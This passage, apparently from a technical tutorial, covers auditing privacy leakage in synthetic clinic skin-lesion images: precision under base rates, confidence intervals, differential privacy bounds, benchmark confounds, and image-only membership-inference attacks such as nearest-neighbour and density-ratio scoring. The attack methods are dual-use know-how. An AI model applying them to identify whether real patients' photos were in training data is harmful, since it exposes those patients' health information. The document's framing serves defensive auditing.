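$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

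In the clinic's audit, half the candidates are members, so the precision is 73/83, or about 88%. If an outsider ran the same attack on 100,000 photos, of which 1,000 were members, it would catch 73 members and wrongly flag 990 of the 99,000 non-members. Of the 1,063 flagged photos, 73, or about 7%, would be members. If 10% of the candidates were members, the precision would be 45%.

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, based a metric on precision for this reason. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) argues that nearly the whole field neglects the base rate, since papers usually report results on equal numbers of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues had preferred TPR and FPR because neither depends on the share of members, which is often unknown. The two positions are compatible,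 because an owner can publish the TPR and FPR and anyone can then calculate the precision for whatever share seems realistic.

There is less agreement on how precise an attack must be to count as a threat. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) requires precision of at least 95% when 10% of the candidates are members, so that a person can't plausibly deny having been in the data. It concludes that attacks on realistic classifiers are a weak threat.

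The standard requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR. No attack can meet it at 1% FPR, because even a TPR of 100% is only 100 times the FPR and gives a precision of 92%. At 0.1% FPR, a TPR of 17.1% would be enough. A result reported only at 1% FPR therefore can't show whether an attack meets the standard.

The standard also seems too strict for the clinic. The relevant share of members depends on what the attacker already knows. An insurer who knows that a patient attended the clinic in the right year might put the chance of membership at 50%, and a flag would raise this to 88%. Even for an insurer who starts at 1%, a flag would raise the chance to 7%, which could prompt questions about the patient's health.

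A real attacker must also choose the threshold without the clinic's list of members. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, measured how much this matters for image classifiers. Their attacker set the threshold using shadow models, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to avoid overfitting, the actual FPR averaged 0.033% and varied widely between classifiers. When 1% of candidates were members, precision averaged 67%, compared with 100% for a threshold set on the classifier's own data. So an owner who sets the threshold on the audit's own photos gives the attacker an advantage, which is reasonable in a cautious test.

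### How much the numbers could move by chance

The clinic's 7.3% comes from 73 photos, and another sample of members would give a slightly different number. For $k$ flagged members out of $n$, *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval:

$$B\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1\right) < \text{TPR} < B\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k\right)$$

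Here $B(q; a, b)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$ has probability $q$. Setting $\alpha = 0.05$ gives a 95% interval, which for the clinic runs from 5.8% to 9.1%.

The FPR is much less certain in relative terms because it rests on 10 photos. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the TPR is held at 7.3% and 1% of candidates are members, the precision could be anywhere between 4% and 13%. The AUC is steadier because it uses every photo. With the same 2,000 photos, an AUC of 0.74 would have an interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.76.

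Low-FPR results are fragile when the collection is small. If half of Chung and colleagues' 924 skin-lesion images were non-members, a 1% FPR would allow at most four false alarms, and the researchers also set some images aside to tune the attack. If that left 231 members and 231 non-members for the test, only two false alarms would be allowed, and a single odd-looking non-member could cause one of them. Catching 18 of the 231 members would give a TPR of 7.8%, close to the 7.9% that Chung and colleagues report, with an interval of about 5% to 12%.

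A low score in such a test may be due to luck. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) checks this by calculating how often a random draw of records from the test set would contain at least as many members as the attack flagged. With 231 photos on each side and two false alarms, guessing would catch eight or more members about 5% of the time. The attack would have to catch at least nine, a TPR of 3.9%, to beat chance at the usual significance level. A measured TPR of 3% would therefore be compatible with guessing.

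*Membership Inference Attacks fueled by Few-Short Learning to detect privacy leakage* (2025) suggests changing what counts as a low FPR in small tests. It allows as many false positives as the natural logarithm of the test-set size, rounded up, which is 4 for 30 photos and 11 for 50,000. This makes a tiny test possible, but if half of the 30 photos are non-members, four false positives give an FPR of 27%, so the result isn't comparable with a TPR at 1% FPR. For a small collection, it is safer to report the raw counts with their intervals and rely more on the AUC.

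The plus-or-minus figures in a paper may not measure this kind of uncertainty. Chung and colleagues ran each experiment twice, on two halves of the data, and report the spread between the runs. For LoRA at rank 16 on faces, the TPR is 7.3% and the spread is 0.000. Even if a run had tested 1,000 members, its own interval would be 5.8% to 9.1%, so the close agreement between the runs is partly a coincidence.

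The Clopper–Pearson interval also assumes that photos are independent. They aren't in Chung and colleagues' face set, which has eight photos of each person, because an attack that succeeds on one photo will probably succeed on others of the same person. This makes the interval too narrow. An owner with several photos per person can estimate the uncertainty better by resampling people instead of photos. Each round draws people at random with replacement, keeps all their photos, and recomputes the metric, and the process is repeated a few thousand times.

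### What differential privacy guarantees

An attack score describes only the attack that someone ran. Differential privacy (DP) instead limits what any attack could achieve, by limiting how much one training record can change the release. In the standard definition, which Steier and colleagues also give, a randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

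$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. The term $\delta$ allows a small departure from the strict limit, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of training records.

The limit on membership attacks follows in a few steps. Take $M$ to be the clinic's whole process, from private photos to released images. Pick one photo $x$, and let $S$ be every possible release that would lead a given attack to flag $x$. Let $D$ be the training set with $x$ and $D'$ the same set without it. Then $\Pr[M(D) \in S]$ is the attack's true-positive rate on $x$, and $\Pr[M(D') \in S]$ is its false-positive rate on $x$. Putting these into the definition and averaging over photos gives

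$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

Nothing in these steps depends on how the attack works, so the limit also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Ignoring $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 allows a TPR of at most 2.7% at 1% FPR. An $\varepsilon$ of 2 allows up to 7.4%, which is just high enough to include the clinic's result. At about 4.6 or higher, the formula allows 100%. An $\varepsilon$ of 10 therefore permits almost any attack result at this FPR, although a generator trained with that setting may leak far less than the guarantee permits.

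The differential privacy guarantee applies to the unit the developers treated as one record. If that unit is a photo and a patient contributed eight, removing the patient means applying the definition eight times. Ignoring $\delta$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ per photo then becomes $\varepsilon = 8$ for the patient, which is too weak to limit an attack's true positive rate at 1% FPR.

### Turning an audit into a lower bound on epsilon

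The same inequality also works in reverse. If an attack achieves a certain TPR and FPR, then $\varepsilon$ can't be smaller than

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

The clinic's rates give $\ln 7.3 \approx 2.0$, ignoring $\delta$. This is only an estimate, because both rates could be off by chance. Using the low end of the TPR interval (5.8%) and the high end of the FPR interval (1.8%) gives a safer bound of about 1.1.

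Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, get more out of the same counts. Their audit has five steps:

1. Assign each private record at random to the training set, with probability $p$, or to a held-out set.
2. Generate the synthetic data from the training set alone.
3. Score every record against the synthetic data and flag those above a threshold.
4. Count the flagged records, $r$, and how many of them came from the training set.
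5. Reject a claimed $\varepsilon$ if the training set supplied more of the flagged records than that $\varepsilon$ could plausibly allow.

With $p = 1/2$, the odds that any record is a member start at 1 to 1. Under $\varepsilon$-DP, seeing the synthetic data can raise them to at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1. More generally, the chance that a flagged record is a member is at most

$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)e^{-\varepsilon}},$$

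and the test compares the number of flagged members with a binomial distribution of $r$ draws with probability $q$.

If a coin toss had decided whether each of the clinic's photos was a member, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 would give $q = 73\%$, or about 61 members among the 83 flagged photos. The clinic would then find 73 less than 1% of the time, so it could reject a claim of $\varepsilon = 1$. The largest $\varepsilon$ it could reject at the 5% level is about 1.4.

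This argument requires random assignment, because otherwise a difference such as the camera used could look like leakage. The clinic must also set the threshold without looking at who is a member. In the worked audit, it instead raised the threshold until exactly 10 non-members remained. To make the bound valid, it could choose the threshold on separate photos, or decide in advance to flag the 83 highest-scoring photos in the audit.

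Amin and colleagues tested their audit only on text. When they asked a language model to rewrite private records without copying sentences or personal details, the audit still gave lower bounds as high as 5.3 for newspaper comments and 5.0 for tweets. After they fine-tuned a model on financial documents, its synthetic output contained 763 pieces of personal information that each matched just one private record. Of these, 271 matched held-out records, which the model had never trained on, and an auditor without those records would have counted all 763 as leaks.

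They also audited text from models trained with a DP guarantee of $\varepsilon = 10$, and every lower bound was zero, so the true $\varepsilon$ could be anywhere from zero to 10. A lower bound above the claimed $\varepsilon$ would refute the guarantee, but one below it doesn't confirm the guarantee, because a stronger attack might raise the bound.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) uses invented records, called canaries, instead of private ones. A random half of the 6,000 canaries went into the training data, and the other half served as non-members. Because canaries contain no private information, auditors can inspect them freely and repeat them in the training data to see how repetition affects leakage. However, the score for canaries may not match the risk to ordinary records. Canaries also displace other training data,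 and with ten copies of each, they replaced 6.4% of the training set.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise leakage by the distance $\mu$ between two normal curves, the same quantity that links AUC and TPR above:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$$

The clinic's rates give $\mu \approx 0.87$. Because a rate of 0 or 1 would make $\mu$ infinite, the clinic adds half a count to each number of flagged canaries and one to each total. It skips the most extreme thresholds, where a few canaries would decide the result, and takes the largest $\mu$ among the remaining thresholds. It then resamples the scores to get a 95% interval.

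They, too, tested this only on text, fine-tuning a language model on the Enron emails, a public archive of company correspondence. To audit the synthetic emails, they trained a second model on them and checked whether it assigned higher probability to the inserted canaries than to the held-out ones. This detected much more leakage than an earlier method that counted pairs of adjacent words. The synthetic emails still leaked considerably less than the fine-tuned model.

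## Assembling members and non-members that make a fair test

Any difference between members and non-members, such as the camera used, can look like leakage. This would happen if the clinic fine-tuned its generator on photos taken up to 2023, then bought a new camera and used photos of later patients as non-members. A difference can also hide leakage. If the newer photos are plainer, they may resemble the generated images more closely, which raises the scores of non-members.

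### Benchmarks that need no model

This mistake is common in published research. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) took eight membership benchmarks of text or captioned images and wrote simple attacks that don't use a model at all. These "blind" attacks beat the best published attack on all eight.

One benchmark took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages dated 2023 or later. Checking whether the latest date in the text was before 2023 caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, while the best real attack caught 43.2%. A classifier that only counted words caught 94.7%. Another benchmark used old books from the online library Project Gutenberg and matched the two groups by publication date. But the library changed its preface format between the times the two groups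 were collected, for example by ending links in ".html" instead of ".htm". A blind attack that used such details caught 55.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, three times as many as the best real attack.

The same thing happens with pictures. VL-MIA is a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. In one part, the non-members are Flickr photos collected after the models were trained, and in another they are images generated by DALL-E. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, trained small classifiers on basic measurements of texture, colour and spatial frequency. The classifiers reached AUCs of 0.991 on the Flickr part and 0.999 on the DALL-E part, compared with 0.942 and 0.840 for the best attacks that used the target model.

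In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) built a replacement test set of 6,000 images, with members and non-members from similar sources and periods. Leading attacks did no better than guessing on these images. Part of the drop in performance may come from the model, which the researchers trained themselves so they could be certain which images were members.

### The model-free check

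An owner can look for such differences before running any attack by training a classifier to tell members from non-members using the photos alone. Miyamoto and colleagues first convert each photo into an embedding with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. They divide the photos into five parts, train a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every photo has a score from a classifier that did not train on it. The AUC of these scores should be close to 0.5. To measure how far it could differ from 0.5 by chance, they shuffle the membership labels 1,000 times and recompute the AUC each time.

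If members and non-members came from the same distribution, the AUC would usually fall between about 0.475 and 0.525 with 1,000 photos on each side. With 231 on each side, as in the skin-cancer example above, the range would be about 0.45 to 0.55, so a small collection can pass despite a moderate difference between the groups. Passing is hard even with careful matching. The three pairs of groups in the replacement benchmark scored 0.515, 0.554 and 0.583, and the last two differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

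The result of the check also depends on the features used. On the DALL-E part of VL-MIA, DINOv2 features gave an AUC of only 0.729, while the basic measurements gave 0.999. DINOv2 probably captures mainly what a picture shows and misses some of the fine texture that distinguishes generated images. An owner should therefore run both versions. The basic measurements are also more likely to reveal differences in compression, for example if the members are original camera files and the non-members came through a messaging app. Re-saving all the images in one format would not remove the traces of earlier compression.

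A second control is to run the same attack on a model trained on entirely different data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this and counts only the excess accuracy on the real target. The clinic could fine-tune a second generator on public lesion photos, make the same number of images, and attack those. If the attack still flags 3% of the clinic's members at a 1% false-positive rate, then about 3 points of its original 7.3% probably reflect differences between the member and non-member photos.

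### Splitting one collection before training

The best way to avoid these differences is to divide a single collection at random. An owner who has not yet fine-tuned the generator can do this in six steps:

1. Gather every photo that could be used for training, and apply the same selection, cropping, captioning and file conversion to all of them.
2. Put near-duplicates into one group. If the audit is about people, also group all photos of the same person.
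3. Toss a coin for each group to decide whether its photos become members or non-members.
4. Set aside some groups from each side for fitting the attack and choosing its threshold.
5. Run the model-free check on the remaining photos.
6. Fine-tune the generator on all the members, including those set aside in step 4, and attack its images.

Photos have to be filtered before they are split into members and non-members, or at least filtered the same way in both groups. Das and colleagues make this point about models whose developers randomly sample web data and then filter it. The training set is no longer a random sample, so the non-members need exactly the same filter. If the clinic drops blurry photos before training, it must also drop blurry non-members. After a random split, the model-free check mainly catches errors of this kind, such as a script that resized only the training photos.

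Near-duplicates across the split between members and non-members make leakage look smaller than it is. If a non-member is almost identical to a member, the attack may flag it because the model trained on nearly the same photo, but the audit counts a false alarm. With 1,000 non-members and a 1% false-positive rate, ten such photos could use up all the false alarms allowed. The owner would then have to set the threshold so high that no other non-member exceeded it, and the attack would catch fewer members.

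Photos of the same person can bias the model-free check. Suppose all eight photos of one patient are members. If six of them are used to train the classifier, it may recognise the patient's skin in the other two and correctly label them as members, even though a coin toss decided membership. All of a person's photos must therefore go in the same one of the five parts. They must also stay together when photos are set aside to fit the attack. Das and colleagues found a similar effect with books. Their blind classifier's AUC on one benchmark fell from 0.914 to 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test data, which still pointed to a real difference between the groups.

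Step 4 prevents the attack from being tuned to the photos used to evaluate it. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (2024) does this by testing attacks on different images from those used to set the threshold or train the attack's classifier. A single division of the photos may still give an unusually good result by chance. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, found that some divisions gave results almost ten times better than others. They recommend repeating the division at least 100 times and reporting the average. This takes little compute because it only reassigns photos between fitting and testing the attack, without retraining the generator.

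A random split also leaves fewer photos for training. If the clinic has 900 photos and holds back half, the generator trained on the other 450 will probably make worse pictures and leak more about each photo than one trained on all 900. If it holds back only a fifth, it has 180 non-members, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm. If the clinic audits the smaller generator and then retrains on all 900 photos for the release, the released images will come from an unaudited generator, and the former non-members will be exposed as well.

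### LAION-mi: matching after the fact

When someone else has already trained a generator, researchers can no longer randomly assign images to be members or non-members. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on LAION, a huge web collection, and kept no test set. According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers had worked around this in two ways, both of which could mislead. Some fine-tuned the generator on a small new dataset and attacked the fine-tuned version. Others took non-members from another dataset, whose images might look different from the training images.

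To show the effect of the first workaround, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on 633 captioned Pokémon pictures and held out another 200 as non-members. They then ran the same attacks on the original model, using a new benchmark called LAION-mi. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR for three of the attacks.

| Attack | Fine-tuned on Pokémon | Original generator, LAION-mi |
|---|---|---|
| Error after partly denoising the image | 99.5% | 2.4% |
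| Denoising loss | 80.9% | 1.9% |
| Comparison with an image generated from the caption | 12.0% | 0.35% |

None of the attacks that Dubiński and colleagues tried on LAION-mi exceeded 2.8% on average. They conclude that results from small fine-tuning sets are weak evidence about the hundreds of millions of images that a generator saw once or a few times in its original training. Their results don't show that the Pokémon figures were wrong for the fine-tuned generator, which had overfitted to its 633 pictures. A clinic that fine-tunes on several hundred similar-looking photos is much closer to the Pokémon case, so the low scores on LAION-mi don't show that its photos are safe.

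The members in the LAION-mi dataset come from the LAION images used to train Stable Diffusion. The non-members come from the same web crawl but were excluded from training because their captions were not in English. A program translated these captions into English. Images in both groups passed the same automatic test of visual appeal.

The researchers first removed candidate non-members that also appeared in the training data. For each of about 160,000 candidates, they retrieved up to 40 similar images and measured the distance to the closest one from the English part of the crawl, using embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They discarded every candidate closer than 0.5, about three quarters of the total. Only about 8% of the images just below this cautious cutoff were real duplicates, so they also discarded many valid non-members. They then inspected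 300 of the remaining images and found no duplicates. By the "rule of three", this puts the true share of duplicates below about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. Even 1% could matter at a 1% false-positive rate, for the reason given above.

The captions still differed enough for a simple classifier to separate the groups with 90% accuracy. Dubiński and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to recognise member captions and kept only the members it misclassified as non-members. They trained another classifier on the new groups and repeated the process for three rounds, drawing fresh candidates from the 600 million available members and keeping those that every classifier so far had misclassified. They call this matching of the two groups "sanitization".

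Afterwards, a classifier did little better than guessing at telling members from non-members by either captions or images. The statistical distance between the two groups' captions fell from 66.4 to 13.5, compared with about 9.8 between random halves of the same group. One drawback is that the members are no longer typical, because each needed a caption that could pass for a machine translation.

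The match was also weaker for unusual captions than on average. For example, 0.3% of member captions contained a non-breaking space, which the translation program couldn't produce, and no non-member caption did. Das and colleagues looked for short strings of characters like this and caught 8.9% of LAION-mi members at a 1% false-positive rate without using the generator, compared with 2.5% for the best real attack. The images seem well matched, since the basic measurements used by Emelyanov and colleagues caught only 1.1%. LAION-mi is therefore safer for testing attacks that use only the image than for those that also use its original caption. For any dataset, the model-free check should use every input the attack uses and report the same metric.

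### When the attack trains on one kind of photo and meets another

The photos used to fit an attack can also differ from those used to test it. Coscia, Ferrari and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic and (Un)Secure*, studied this with pictures of vehicles. Their attack learns to distinguish Stable Diffusion images from real photos in COCO, a public collection that served as the non-members. It then labels new photos as members if they look more like the generated images. The researchers selected the test members from LAION by how closely their captions matched the COCO captions.

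The attack was right 75.6% of the time with closely matched captions but only 52.7% of the time with loosely matched ones, and Coscia and colleagues conclude that attacks become unreliable when the data distributions diverge. The AUC fell much less, from 0.650 to 0.619, which suggests that most of the drop in accuracy came from a change in the proportion of members to non-members. Going by the sizes of their datasets, always answering "non-member" would have scored about 72% in the first test and 35% in the second, because those were the shares of non-members in each test set.

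Their experiment also fails the model-free check. A classifier they trained on LAION and COCO photos, without using the generator, separated new photos from the two collections with an AUC of 0.972. Even the modest AUCs of 0.650 and 0.619 might therefore reflect a difference between the collections. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* lists the same pairing of LAION members and COCO non-members as defective.

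### FlickrMIA-25

Tests on newer generators need more recent non-members. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlickrMIA-25 to test a query attack on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and on closed generators from OpenAI and Google. The members come from LAION, and the non-members are Flickr photos published after January 1, 2025, too late for these generators' training sets. The Flickr part of VL-MIA has a similar design, and simple classifiers could separate its members from its non-members almost perfectly, so Qi and colleagues also filtered the photos to bring the two groups' CLIP embeddings closer together. After filtering, their model-free check had an accuracy of 51.8%, compared with 53.3% on LAION-mi.

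That is encouraging, but the check used only CLIP embeddings and a classifier restricted to simple rules, so it could have missed differences in compression or fine texture. Another result suggests that some difference remains. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, an older attack based on how well the generator denoises a photo had an AUC of 0.35. An AUC this far below 0.5 means the generator tended to denoise non-members better than members, which training on the members would not cause. The later Flickr photos may simply be easier to denoise. The member labels are also less certain for the closed generators, because OpenAI and Google have not disclosed their training data.

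### Generated images among the candidates

After the clinic publishes its synthetic lesions, anyone collecting lesion photos from the web may include some synthetic ones by mistake. Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026), in *MGI*, tested how this affects membership attacks. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 2,500 COCO photos and ran an attack that measures how much a photo's caption helps the generator denoise it. The attack identified 36.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when the non-members were real photos. It identified none when they were the generator's own images, because those images scored even higher than the members.

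A few generated images among the candidates could therefore ruin an audit. If 11 of the clinic's 1,000 non-members were its own generated images and all scored higher than any member, the measured TPR at 1% FPR would be zero, however much the generator leaked. Mistaking generated images for members would instead inflate the measured TPR. The problem is most obvious in an image-only attack based on similarity, because a released image in the candidate pool matches itself exactly.

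Zhao and colleagues remove generated images before testing for membership. A generated image has already come out of Stable Diffusion's decoder, so passing it through the whole autoencoder (encoder and decoder, written $A$ here) usually changes it less than it changes a real photo. They compare the error of a first reconstruction with that of a second:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{MSE}(x, A(x))}{\text{MSE}(A(x), A(A(x)))}$$

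MSE is the mean squared difference between two images, and a low $\rho$ suggests that $x$ was generated. The method separated members from generated images with a TPR of 99.9% at 1% FPR. A membership attack on the remaining real photos then caught 35.7% of members, about as many as before. LoRA normally leaves the autoencoder unchanged, so the clinic could run this filter with the public version. The filter may work less well on resized or compressed images, or on images from other generators.

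Sometimes the members are generated images, for example when a clinic adds synthetic lesions to a small training set. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a second generator on 5,000 images from a first one. The attack appeared to catch 99.9% of these members when the non-members were real photos, but it caught only 5.4% when the non-members were unused images from the first generator. Almost all of its apparent success came from distinguishing generated images from real ones, so a clinic that trains on synthetic lesions should also keep some out of training to use as non-members.

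## Testing a fixed set of released images

An outsider who has only the clinic's published images $s_1, \dots, s_m$ has to check whether the candidate photo $x$ has closer or more numerous neighbours among them than a photo outside the training set would have. This is difficult because some photos look like many others, whether or not the generator trained on them.

### Distance to the closest image

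Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, assume that a photo is more likely to be a member if the generator is more likely to produce it. They estimate that likelihood by giving each released image a weight that falls with its distance $L$ from the candidate:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp\left(-L(x, s_i)\right)$$

Distant images add almost nothing to this sum, so the attack keeps only the largest term, which belongs to the closest image. The attacker measures the distance from $x$ to every released image, takes the smallest, and flags $x$ if it is below a threshold. As a score that is higher for likely members, this is

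$$\text{score}(x) = -\min_{i} L(x, s_i).$$

Adding more terms made almost no difference in their experiments, which used GANs and VAEs. Against a GAN trained on 512 CelebA faces, the attack reached an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.79 with 2,048 faces and to 0.51 with 20,000, barely better than guessing. Matsumoto's team saw a similar fall for a diffusion model when the training set grew from 600 to 12,000 images. The clinic's several hundred photos are therefore in the range where this simple test can work.

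### Counting images within a radius

A single close image can be a coincidence. Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, instead count the share of released images that fall within a radius $r$ of the candidate:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[L(x, s_i) \le r\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the image is inside the radius and 0 otherwise. The radius has to be small. One test used images from a VAE trained on 6,000 handwritten digits, and the attack had to tell a set of 100 members from a set of 100 non-members. With a radius that included 1% of all candidate–image pairs, the attack chose correctly 58.5% of the time. With the paper's preferred radius, it was right 99.75% of the time. A standard density estimate that gave some weight to every image did no better than guessing.

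The preferred radius is the median, over all the candidates, of the distance to the closest released image:

$$r = \underset{x}{\text{median}}\left(\min_{i} L(x, s_i)\right)$$

Exactly half of the candidate photos then have at least one released image inside the radius, and the attack flags them. The closest-image test would flag the same photos with its threshold at the median, so counting images inside the radius adds information only when the attacker ranks the flagged photos against each other.

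The attack classified single photos correctly about 60% of the time. Because it flags half of an evenly mixed group, it caught about 60% of members and wrongly flagged about 40% of non-members. To reach a 1% false-positive rate, the attacker would have to require several released images inside the radius. That takes a large release, because in a small one most counts are 0 or 1 and many photos tie. The median rule also needs a group of candidates, so someone with one photo would have to set the radius from other photos of the same kind.

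The comparison itself is cheap. With a million generated images, it took about seven minutes on a rented machine that cost $0.90 an hour.

### Averaging the closest few

Chung and colleagues use a compromise between the closest image and a count. Their image-only attack, the one behind the skin-cancer result, has five steps:

1. Run the candidate and every released image through a pretrained encoder $e$, which turns each into an embedding.
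2. Compute the similarity between the candidate's embedding and that of each released image.
3. Keep the $k$ highest similarities and average them.
4. Do the same for the auxiliary photos, and fit a classifier that predicts membership from this average.
5. Apply the classifier to photos whose membership it has not seen.

With $N_k(x)$ for the $k$ released images most similar to $x$, the average is

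$$a(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \text{sim}\left(e(x), e(s_i)\right).$$

The attack is adapted from one by Pang and Wang, which compares a candidate photo only with images made for that candidate, for example from its own caption. The adapted version searches the whole release, so the attacker doesn't need to know which prompt produced which image. The same test can therefore run on images from any method, including data condensation, which has no prompts.

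The test used the CelebA faces, the skin-cancer images and the chest X-rays. The skin images come from the public Fitzpatrick17k collection and show 375 basal cell carcinomas, 192 melanomas and 357 squamous cell carcinomas. The 2,000 X-rays come from the CheXpert collection, with 500 each for an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia and no finding. The scores vary a good deal with the fine-tuning method and its settings.

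The attacker knows some members and non-members, but the attack makes little use of this knowledge because the classifier receives only one number per photo. If it flags photos above a similarity threshold, the known members only help to set that threshold. They don't change how the photos rank, so they don't affect the AUC or the TPR at 1% FPR. An owner who wants a cautious test could give the classifier several numbers per photo, such as the highest similarity, the averages for a few values of $k$, and the similarity to real photos from outside the training set.

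The paper doesn't name the encoder, the value of $k$ or the type of classifier, so anyone repeating the test has to take them from the released code or choose their own. The tables include a control in which the "released" images were apparently the real training photos. The attack scored a perfect 1.000 on both metrics, as it should when every member can match itself. An owner can run the same control in a few minutes to catch a broken script, but passing it doesn't show that the attack can detect anything subtler than a copy.

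### An ordinary photo that looks like a member

All three scores are misleading in the same way for ordinary-looking photos. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clinic has released 3,000 images and an attacker holds two candidates. Photo A, a member, shows an unusual lesion with a ragged edge, while photo B, a non-member, shows a very common kind of lesion. The attacker also has 3,000 reference photos of real lesions from a public collection that the clinic didn't use.

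| | Photo A (member, unusual) | Photo B (non-member, ordinary) |
|---|---|---|
| Three highest similarities to released images | 0.82, 0.78, 0.74 | 0.88, 0.86, 0.84 |
| Their average | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Released images with similarity of at least 0.70 | 6 | 60 |
| Reference photos with similarity of at least 0.70 | 1 | 63 |
| Released count divided by reference count | 6.0 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.80 on the average, the attack flags B and misses A. The closest-image test also ranks B above A, at 0.88 to 0.82, and so does the count, at 60 to 6. B has many neighbours among the released images because any competent generator of skin lesions makes many pictures like it.

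The reference photos, which are real photos unrelated to the clinic, show how many neighbours each candidate should have even if it was not used in training. B has about as many neighbours among the released images as among the reference photos, so its 60 neighbours are no evidence of membership. A has six times as many as expected. A threshold of 2 on the ratio of released-image neighbours to reference neighbours classifies both photos correctly.

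The mistake matters most at a low false-positive rate, where the threshold must be above almost all the ordinary non-members and so misses members like A. It also occurs in text, where Amin and colleagues call such false matches "phantom disclosures". One cause they give is generalisation, as with B.

### Dividing by the density of reference photos

DOMIAS, a method by van Breugel and colleagues (2023), turns this correction into a score. It divides the density of the synthetic data at the candidate, $p_S$, by the density of the reference data, $p_R$:

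$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{p_S(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

The counts in the table give a crude estimate of this ratio. When the counts are small, the estimate is very sensitive to single photos: one more reference photo near A would halve its score, and one fewer would make it infinite. Adding 1 to every count reduces this sensitivity and gives scores of 3.5 for A and 0.95 for B.

Another option is to fix the number of neighbours and measure how far away they are. Let $r_S(x)$ be the distance to the $k$-th closest of the $m$ released images and $r_R(x)$ the distance to the $k$-th closest of $n$ reference photos. In a feature space with $D$ dimensions, the usual nearest-neighbour estimate of density is proportional to $k / (m\,r_S^D)$, so

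$$\frac{\hat p_S(x)}{\hat p_R(x)} = \frac{n}{m}\left(\frac{r_R(x)}{r_S(x)}\right)^{D}.$$

Since $n$, $m$ and $D$ are the same for every candidate, the ranking depends only on $r_R / r_S$. Suppose $k = 3$ and the distance is one minus the similarity. If the third-closest reference photo has a similarity of 0.60 to A and 0.85 to B, the ratio is 0.40/0.26, or 1.5, for A and 0.15/0.16, or 0.94, for B. This version divides by zero only if the release contains exact copies.

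Chen and colleagues make a similar correction with a second generator trained on other data. They subtract the candidate's distance to the closest image from that reference generator:

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = \min_{i} L(x, s_i) - \min_{j} L(x, s'_j),$$

where the $s'_j$ are the reference generator's images and a low value suggests membership. For GANs trained on 20,000 CelebA faces, this raised the image-only AUC by at most 0.01. There was little signal to recover in that case, since the uncorrected attack scored between 0.51 and 0.53. On intensive-care records, which are tables and not images, the same correction raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.84 with 2,048 training records. An attacker who knows that the clinic started from Stable Diffusion could use the public version as the reference generator, prompting it with the same disease names.

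The correction is only as good as the reference photos. If the public collection has few photos of dark skin and the clinic treats many dark-skinned patients, the reference density will be too low for those patients' photos, and the attack will tend to flag them whether or not they are members. An owner can avoid this by using some of the held-out non-members as references, but those photos can't also serve as test photos. DOMIAS can need many reference photos. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) cites a DOMIAS experiment with 500 training records, 500 test non-members and 10,000 reference records.

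The mix of diseases in the released images also affects the scores. In the Fitzpatrick17k subset, melanomas make up 21% of the photos. If a clinic with that mix released equal numbers of each cancer, melanomas would be 33% of the release, and every melanoma photo would score about 1.6 times too high, whether or not it was in the training set. The attacker should therefore compare each candidate only with released and reference images of the same disease.

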